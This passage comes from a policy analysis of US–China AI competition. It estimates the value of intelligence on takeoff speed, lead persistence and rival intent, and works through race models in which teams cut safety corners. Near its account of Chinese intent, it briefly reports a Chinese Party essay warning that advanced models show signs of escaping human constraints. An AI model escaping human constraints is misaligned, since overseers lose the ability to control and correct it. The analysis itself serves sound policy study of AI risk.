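If analysts ran PRIM on the cases where pressing ahead fails, they would get a box with limits on takeoff speed and lead persistence. The box would not include the rival's hostility, because hostility has no effect on whether pressing ahead fails. Yet hostility is the only one of the three facts worth learning on its own, because it determines whether the alternative would work. An agency that took its questions only from the favoured policy's box would miss the most useful one, so it also needs to map where the alternatives fail.

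The same thing happens in a worked example from Straub and colleagues, which compares three systems for protection against a hazard. They cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. With expected damage included, the totals are 18.3, 15.8 and 17.1 million, so the middle system is the best choice and the cheapest is the worst. But learning the true strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, 459,000 euros, because that system would be the best buy if it turned out to be strong. Learning the strength of the middle system is worth 81,000 euros. Learning the strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing, because its price alone exceeds the expected total for the middle one.

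The value of learning several facts also isn't the sum of their separate values. Learning either takeoff speed or lead persistence alone is worth nothing, but learning both is worth 0.125. Learning intent alone is also worth 0.125, and learning all three is worth no more than that, because once the government knows the rival's intent, the other two facts can't improve its choice. An agency that scored each question separately and then funded the top few could easily miss a valuable pair or pay twice for the same benefit.

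The last 0.125 of expected loss comes from the one world in eight where takeoff is fast, the lead is short and the rival is hostile. Both policies fail in that world, so intelligence cannot reduce this loss, and the government would need a third policy to do so.

A small change in the probabilities can change the zeros in the table, because the two policies are exactly tied once takeoff is known to be fast. If the chance of a short lead were 0.6 instead of 0.5, learning that takeoff is fast would favour the slowdown, and knowing takeoff speed alone would be worth 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. That is still only a third of the value of knowing intent, which would rise to 0.15.

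Some things can't be learned yet because they haven't happened. In Straub and colleagues' example, perfect knowledge of everything, including the greatest load the system will ever face, would be worth 2.3 million euros, but perfect knowledge of only what could be learned by studying the system would be worth 0.92 million. Similarly, spying can't reveal how a rival would respond to a slowdown if the rival hasn't decided.

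### How accurate does a report have to be?

Intelligence on intent is rarely certain. Suppose the agency's report is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the rival is hostile. If the agency reports that the rival is hostile, the government presses ahead, as it would have done without the report. If the agency reports that the rival is not hostile, the chance of hostility falls from 50 to 20 percent. The slowdown then fails 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for pressing ahead, so the government switches to the slowdown.

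The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225, so the report is worth 0.025, a fifth of the value of certainty. If failure would cost $100 billion, the government should pay up to $2.5 billion for this report and up to $12.5 billion for a perfect one.

At 75 percent accuracy, a reassuring report lowers the chance of hostility only to 25 percent. The two policies are then tied, so the report is worth nothing. Below 75 percent, the government should press ahead whatever the report says, even if the report is far more accurate than a coin toss.

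The two kinds of error also differ in importance. Let m be the chance that the agency mistakes a hostile rival for a peaceful one, and f the chance of the opposite mistake. As long as the report is good enough to act on, its value is:

0.125 − 0.375m − 0.125f

Missing a hostile rival is three times as harmful as a false alarm. An agency with a miss rate of m = 0.1 and a false alarm rate of f = 0.3 is right 80 percent of the time on average, the same as an agency with both rates at 0.2, but its report is worth 0.05, twice as much. The ratio of harms depends on the policies and probabilities, so analysts who know which choice their report will inform can decide which mistake to guard against.

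Two weak sources can be valuable together even if neither is worth anything alone. Suppose two sources are each 75 percent accurate and err independently. If both report that the rival is not hostile, the chance of hostility drops to 10 percent and the government switches to the slowdown. Together the sources are worth about 0.047, nearly twice as much as the single 80 percent report. But if the second source only repeats the first, the pair is worth nothing.

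### Using the runs from scenario discovery

Straub and colleagues describe a way to estimate these values from runs analysts already have, as long as the runs include the outcome of every policy for the same sets of inputs. For each policy, the method fits a smooth curve of average loss against the input in question. At each run's value of that input, it picks the policy with the lowest curve. It then averages the losses the model produced under those picks and compares the result with the average loss from the single best policy. The curves are harder to fit when the question is about several inputs at once.

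Analysts should first weight the runs by what the government believes, and repeat the calculation for several sets of beliefs.

There is an even quicker calculation for a box. If all failures are equally bad and the favoured policy is still the better one outside the box, knowing whether the world lies inside the box is worth:

support × (density − the alternative's failure rate inside the box)

In the earlier invented example, export controls failed in 60 percent of the runs with a short lead and a fast takeoff, which made up a quarter of all runs. A negotiated slowdown failed 30 percent of the time everywhere. If a government that would otherwise use export controls knew whether the world was in this wide box, its chance of failure would fall by 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.075. For the narrow box, which adds a hostile rival, the reduction is 0.14 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.077. Learning about hostility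 as well would therefore add only 0.002 to the reduction, although it raises the density from 0.60 to 0.85. (A real slowdown would presumably fail more often against a hostile rival, which could change this result.) If the slowdown failed 70 percent of the time in the wide box, knowing about that box would not help, because the government would keep its export controls either way.

The drawbacks of each policy matter just as much. In Sytsma's simulation, whether technology feeds its own growth is by far the best predictor of a hundredfold gap. But denial has no drawbacks for the follower in the model, so the follower should use it in every run, and learning about the technology can't change its choice.

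Suppose instead that medium denial costs 0.3 times as much as a hundredfold gap, and that the follower knows it is heading for one. Denial averts 6.2 percent of these gaps when the technology feeds itself and 67.5 percent when it doesn't, so it is worth the cost only in the second case. In Sytsma's sample, 96 percent of these runs have self-feeding technology. The follower would therefore skip denial by default, and learning the truth would be worth about 0.015. If the two kinds of run were equally common, the same fact would be worth about 0.12. (Both figures ignore any benefit from delaying the gap.)

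Little published work combines scenario discovery with the value of information. Neither Wilmes nor Sytsma calculated the value of learning a fact about the rival. Water planners on the Colorado River have come closer than anyone studying AI competition. Analysts there used scenario discovery to find the conditions in which supplies would fall short, and follow-up work simulated how a planner's beliefs about those conditions would change with each decade's river flows. In one simulated future where the river was heading for severe decline, a planner who gave this a 25 percent chance in 2012 was still not certain of it by 2040. Such work helps a planner judge when to act on evidence, but choosing which evidence to collect is a different problem.

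### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The choice between the two policies depends only on which of two probabilities is larger. Let h be the probability that the rival is hostile, and t the probability that takeoff is fast and the lead is short. The slowdown is better whenever h is less than t, even if the three conditions are related, because each policy's expected loss depends on only one of these probabilities. So people can choose a policy without settling on the worked example's probability of one half for each condition, which nobody would agree on under deep uncertainty.

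Analysts can then ask which side of the line the evidence supports. One adviser might put the chance of a fast takeoff at 80 percent and the chance that a short lead would follow one at 25 percent. Another might put these chances at 25 and 80 percent. They disagree about takeoff, but both have a t of 20 percent, so both should prefer the slowdown only if they think the chance of a hostile rival is below 20 percent. They can therefore set aside their disagreement about takeoff and discuss how likely a hostile rival is.

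If pressing ahead would be three times as harmful when it fails, the two advisers' cut-off rises from 20 to 60 percent.

Lempert and colleagues describe this search for the dividing line as running risk analysis backward. Their chart of the terrorism insurance law shades the combinations of assumptions under which the law saves money and marks the official estimate with a dot. A reader can see how far the dot would have to move to change whether the law saves money, without accepting anyone's probabilities.

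The dividing line for a rival's intent can be quite specific. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, the laggard joins a pause only if it considers catastrophe at least 3.8 times as bad as losing the race.

Forecasters could help estimate h if they were asked whether China would keep to a slowdown that the United States had also accepted. That question bears directly on h, unlike the question of when AGI will arrive. It is also conditional, which is the kind of question Sarma and colleagues recommend. They think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes, and they suggest asking, for example, how AI capabilities would develop under different diplomatic scenarios.

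People who disagree about policy can still agree on what to find out. If hostility is independent of the other two conditions, perfect knowledge of it is worth the smaller of h and t, minus h × t. Here are the values when t is 0.25:

| Chance that the rival is hostile | Better policy without more information | Value of learning intent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Slowdown | 0.04 |
| 10% | Slowdown | 0.08 |
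| 25% | Tied | 0.19 |
| 50% | Press ahead | 0.13 |
| 70% | Press ahead | 0.08 |
| 90% | Press ahead | 0.03 |

An adviser who thinks the chance of hostility is 10 percent and one who thinks it is 70 percent want opposite policies, yet both should value learning the rival's intent equally, at 0.075 before rounding. This information is worth most to an adviser whose estimate is right at the point where the preferred policy changes, and least to one who is already nearly sure of the rival's intent.

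### Plans that say what would change them

A government can also choose a policy now and decide in advance what would make it switch. In the literature on adaptive plans, a signpost is the thing to watch, and a trigger is the value that sets off a prepared response. In the Southern California water agency's adaptive plan, the signpost was the gap between supply and demand, and the trigger was a maximum size for that gap.

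In the worked example, one adaptive plan is to press ahead but switch to a slowdown if takeoff turns out to be fast and the lead short. Another is to start with a slowdown but press ahead if the rival turns out to be hostile. If switching late works as well as making the right choice at the start, both plans have an expected loss of 0.125. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on which switch is harder to make late. If a late slowdown would fail half the time even with a rival that isn't hostile, the first plan's expected loss rises to about 0.19. The second plan does worse if the government loses ground to a cheating rival before it notices.

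A trigger can also be a level of belief. If t is 25 percent, a government that is pressing ahead should switch to a slowdown once it thinks the chance of hostility is below 25 percent. An adviser who starts at 50 percent would switch after one reassuring report of 80 percent accuracy. An adviser who starts at 70 percent would be at 37 percent after one such report and 13 percent after a second, independent one. The two advisers could therefore agree beforehand to switch after two reassuring reports, even though they would disagree after one.

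Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, found that analysts mostly choose signposts by expert judgement, sometimes with help from scenario discovery, and have no systematic way to test them before use. They propose judging individual signposts by two criteria: whether the signpost tracks the uncertainty that matters (relevance), and whether analysts can recover its true value from the data without too much error or noise (observability).

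These criteria often conflict, as they did when Raso and colleagues tested two signposts on river data for Niamey, the capital of Niger. In their hypothetical plan, drawn up in 1985, the city would raise its levees if floods became likely more than once in 25 years. The first signpost, the average of the yearly peak flows over 15 years, was steadier but hardly reflects changes in how much floods vary. The second, the highest flow in 25 years, also reflects those changes but is noisier. The average began to rise in 1997, while the maximum stayed below its lowest trigger value until 2010. By 2012 both had passed their triggers. Raso and colleagues suggest treating the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation.

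They also propose that the set of signposts as a whole should cover every critical uncertainty and contain as few signposts as possible. Some signposts, like takeoff speed and lead persistence in the worked example, are informative only in combination, so analysts have to assess them together. Others are redundant and can give planners a false sense of confirmation.

One signpost can cover several uncertainties if the response to all of them is the same. Suppose a government would switch to a slowdown whenever its lead became short. It could then track the gap between its own best systems and the rival's without finding out why the gap was closing. Sullivan and Feldman point out that the reason matters for chip controls, so a government using those controls would need one signpost for Chinese chip production and another for theft and imitation.

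According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some of the risk management frameworks that AI companies and governments are developing trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of danger appears. The aim is to avoid acting too early, on thin evidence, or too late. An AI competition policy would need similar triggers based on a rival's behaviour, but the rival has reasons to hide the evidence.

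## Can those facts be learned in time, and would learning them help?

Some evidence is hard to hide, such as a gigawatt data centre, which shows up on satellite images. But a laboratory can use a new model in secret for months. Other facts, such as whether a rival would keep a promise it hasn't made, may not exist yet.

### Takeoff speed

Google DeepMind's two statements in late 2026 about AI-driven research seem to conflict. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's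 growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Recursive self-improvement here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If each advance is harder to find than the last, that help could keep progress steady rather than speed it up. The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that AI helps a lot but works with little independence. The share of code changes that were roughly three-quarters AI work rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, yet about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, Google DeepMind lists both of its critical levels for AI research, one for automation and one for acceleration, as not reached.

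The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of takeoff speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company accepts that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, AI that did all of it instantly would at most double the pace of research.

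Direct measurements of progress disagree. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compared them in August 2026. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Epoch has less reason to favour either answer, but outsiders mostly have to wait for a model's release before they can test it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming. Even if it is, that wouldn't settle the speed of takeoff, since IFP thinks full automation might only keep progress on its current trend.

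The companies have better evidence internally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. IFP would also track how often people review the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. American law requires companies to disclose very little of this.

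Even with good data, outsiders would need time to recognise a takeoff. In the fast case described earlier, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months, each quicker than the last. Suppose outsiders can't tell a real change from noise until progress is six months ahead of the old trend. They would recognise the takeoff after nearly 13 months, with a little over four months and almost five doublings left. If their data also arrived three months late, they would have about six weeks left.

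Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Talk of self-improving AI may attract investors, and a report of no speed-up may reassure regulators. A company could also stop publishing and keep its best models for its own research, although a sudden stop can itself be a clue. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that American scientists began concealing their work on nuclear fission around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable.

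Sytsma's RAND study advises governments to watch for feedback instead of capability milestones. One impressive model can show how far ahead a country is, but not whether its lead is helping it pull further ahead. To find out, an agency has to repeat the same measurements and see, for example, whether each generation of models shortens the work on the next. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026 is not reliable evidence of such feedback, because a company can change its release dates without changing the pace of its research.

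### How long the lead lasts

In 2026 Chinese models were months behind American ones, not years. Kyle Chan's testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), and Anthropic's paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), both put the lag at several months or more. IFP estimates a lag of around eight months for Chinese models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

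The gap in capability can widen even when the lag in months stays the same. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, with an eight-month lag, the leader's models can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower's. If the doubling time fell to 3.5 months, then with the same lag they could handle tasks nearly five times as long as the follower's.

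Nobody can measure the lag behind a particular model until the follower catches up with it. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a similarly capable model widely by the end of the year. If no such model has appeared by early 2027, the American lead has probably grown. But a Chinese laboratory might have one and keep it private, and Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are already becoming less willing to release their best models.

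Chips give earlier warning, because a laboratory needs them before it can train a model. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic believes the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

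Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese laboratories, accuses them of distilling its models and campaigns for tighter controls. Kyle Chan agrees that controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term, but expects the controls to speed up its chip industry later. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more.

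These figures are compatible, since Chinese companies can take over their home market while falling further behind in total computing power, and the total matters more for the lead. But a shortage of chips is weak evidence for a lead of 12 to 24 months, because Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage.

An agency also needs to know how they have done it. Kyle Chan's list includes more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation. Distillation can't explain everything, since Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations, but it is one of the easier methods to conceal. The distillation campaigns that American companies detected used networks of accounts to disguise where the requests came from.

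Public statements about the lead can be strategic too. Chinese executives complain that export controls leave them short of chips, while officials and state media call the controls futile. Anthropic suspects the officials of trying to influence American policy. But the executives also have a motive to influence it, because they want to buy the chips.

### What China wants

Intent is the hardest of the three to observe. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic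 planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

Chinese leaders may have begun to fear losing control of AI, which would make them more willing to join a slowdown. Or they may want a larger role in writing international rules, or hope that the United States will slow down first. A government with any of these motives could publish the same essay. Even sincere fear wouldn't settle how China would act. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, the laggard compares catastrophe with losing the race, and the essay is evidence only about how China's leaders view catastrophe.

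Western analysts also disagree about how to interpret China's behaviour. Kyle Chan believes that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and points out that much of the American talk of a race comes from technology companies with an interest in it. Anthropic considers the Communist Party highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, citing the Party's spending on AI and chips and its use of AI for surveillance and hacking.

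A government could want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence, so these views conflict less than they seem to. We can't tell from the spending which aim China has, because a country afraid of being cut off from foreign chips would make the same effort to become self-sufficient, which Kyle Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, as one preparing to race.

The number of chips a Chinese company has bought is secret, but a spy could find it out because somebody knows it. If China's leaders haven't decided whether they would keep to a slowdown in 2028, there is no answer yet for a spy to find, and their decision may depend on what Washington does next. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

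An agency could still learn what else the decision is likely to depend on, such as how dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is and whose advice they trust. It could also estimate how quickly China could act if its leaders changed their minds. A country with far fewer chips than its rival needs time to build or buy more, which gives the rival some warning.

Governments can test a rival's intent by making offers that would be hard for an insincere rival to accept. China could endorse a slowdown in a speech and keep racing, but racing would be much harder with inspectors in its data centres. A refusal would be less informative than an acceptance, because a sincere government might also refuse for fear that inspectors would steal its secrets.

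### What agencies could collect

IFP makes two detailed proposals for American intelligence. One is a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology, drawn from the National Security Agency, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. It would collect information from regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, computer systems and chip companies. Analysts across the agencies would have access to the raw material and warn senior officials about imminent dangers, evasion of export controls and broken safety commitments.

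The other proposal is to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. IFP compares this to tracking nuclear material. Agencies would combine satellite images and infrared sensing with human sources, intercepted communications and records of the chip supply chain. They could use these methods without China's consent, and would probably have to rely on them if the two countries made a deal before better ways of checking compliance were ready.

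Monitoring computing power seems the more useful of the two for a government considering a slowdown, since a hidden data centre is an obvious way to cheat. But knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what is running on them. Engineers are working on ways to check, such as recording a data centre's power use or rerunning a small sample of its computations. None of these methods is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem.

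The joint organisation would be better at uncovering secrets about takeoff and the lead. Its list of targets omits the Party leaders who would decide whether to keep an agreement, though American agencies presumably watch them already. IFP also wants the agencies and companies to mislead foreign spies. If China does the same, both sides will get less accurate reports, and some may be too inaccurate to act on.

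### Can information make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that better information can make a race more dangerous for everyone. A government can ignore a fact that doesn't help it, but it can't stop a rival from reacting to what the rival knows.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When μ is high, capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners on safety.

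Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. With two teams, the choices are:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, both teams choose s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins and chooses s = gap/e, up to a maximum of 1, where the gap is its lead in capability.

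If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. But the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e), which gives the first result.

Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both are public |
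|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is the safest case in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now know much more about their own abilities, so the last two columns are more relevant.

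Making capabilities public usually raises the risk in those columns, because the leader then knows when a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. As capability becomes more important, the danger from weak teams shrinks faster than the danger from a close race. But when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

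### Who gains from spying?

In the same model, a government can gain from intelligence that makes nobody safer. Let e be 1 and μ be 2, and let each country's payoff be its chance of winning without a disaster. At first, countries A and B each know only their own capability. A then secretly learns B's capability, and B carries on as before. A can now choose the highest level of safety that still lets it win.

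| Who knows the rival's capability | A's payoff | B's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Only A | 0.50 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Both, openly | 0.29 | 0.29 | 42% |

A gains 0.17 from its secret and B loses the same amount, while the risk of disaster doesn't change. When A can win easily, it no longer needs to cut corners. But A can also cut corners to win races it would otherwise have lost to a stronger and safer B. The two effects cancel out with these numbers.

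If B learns A's capability as well, and both countries know this, B's payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.29, so B has reason to spy in return. Yet both countries are worse off, and the risk of disaster is higher, than when neither knew the other's capability. An agency that counted only its own government's gain would overlook this harm.

### When the stronger side can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Their formula for the chance of winning is the same as in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, but with m in place of 1/σ. They call m decisiveness, and it sets how much a small lead matters. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

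Armstrong and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, cutting corners is less likely to change who wins, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Countries that discover they are far apart also compete less. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once m passes 6. The difference may not matter much there, since the formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with either kind of information if m is infinite.

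In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI badly, because the country that is behind can also run dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also let the loser's safety count. Each country then relies partly on the other to prevent a disaster. If both countries' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, the level of safety they choose without any information can fall by 45 percent.

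They illustrate their argument with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up the contest. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, but it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The Americans also sped up after the launch of Sputnik, which was a real demonstration in a close race.

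South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a close race with private information, but the example fits poorly because South Africa was never close to matching either superpower. The missile case is better evidence that false information can provoke a race. But the Americans kept building after they learned the truth, so correcting the error didn't end the race.

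How decisive an AI race would be depends largely on takeoff speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to see a race as more decisive when they expect faster progress. Evidence of a fast takeoff could therefore make a close race more dangerous just by convincing both sides that a small lead matters. Anthropic expects a contest without a finish line. If that is right, the race is less decisive, and openness about capabilities is more likely to help.

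Both models are about information on capabilities, but information on a rival's actions can have a different effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hold back because each can quickly see and match the other's moves. Monitoring data centres could make a slowdown between countries possible in the same way, even if it also revealed how close the race was.

Governments can also choose what to share. Evidence that AI systems are dangerous, or that both sides are keeping an agreement, gives a rival reasons to be careful, but evidence that the rival is only weeks behind may make it less careful. A government can hide how close the race is only while the best models are secret, because anyone can compare models once companies release them.
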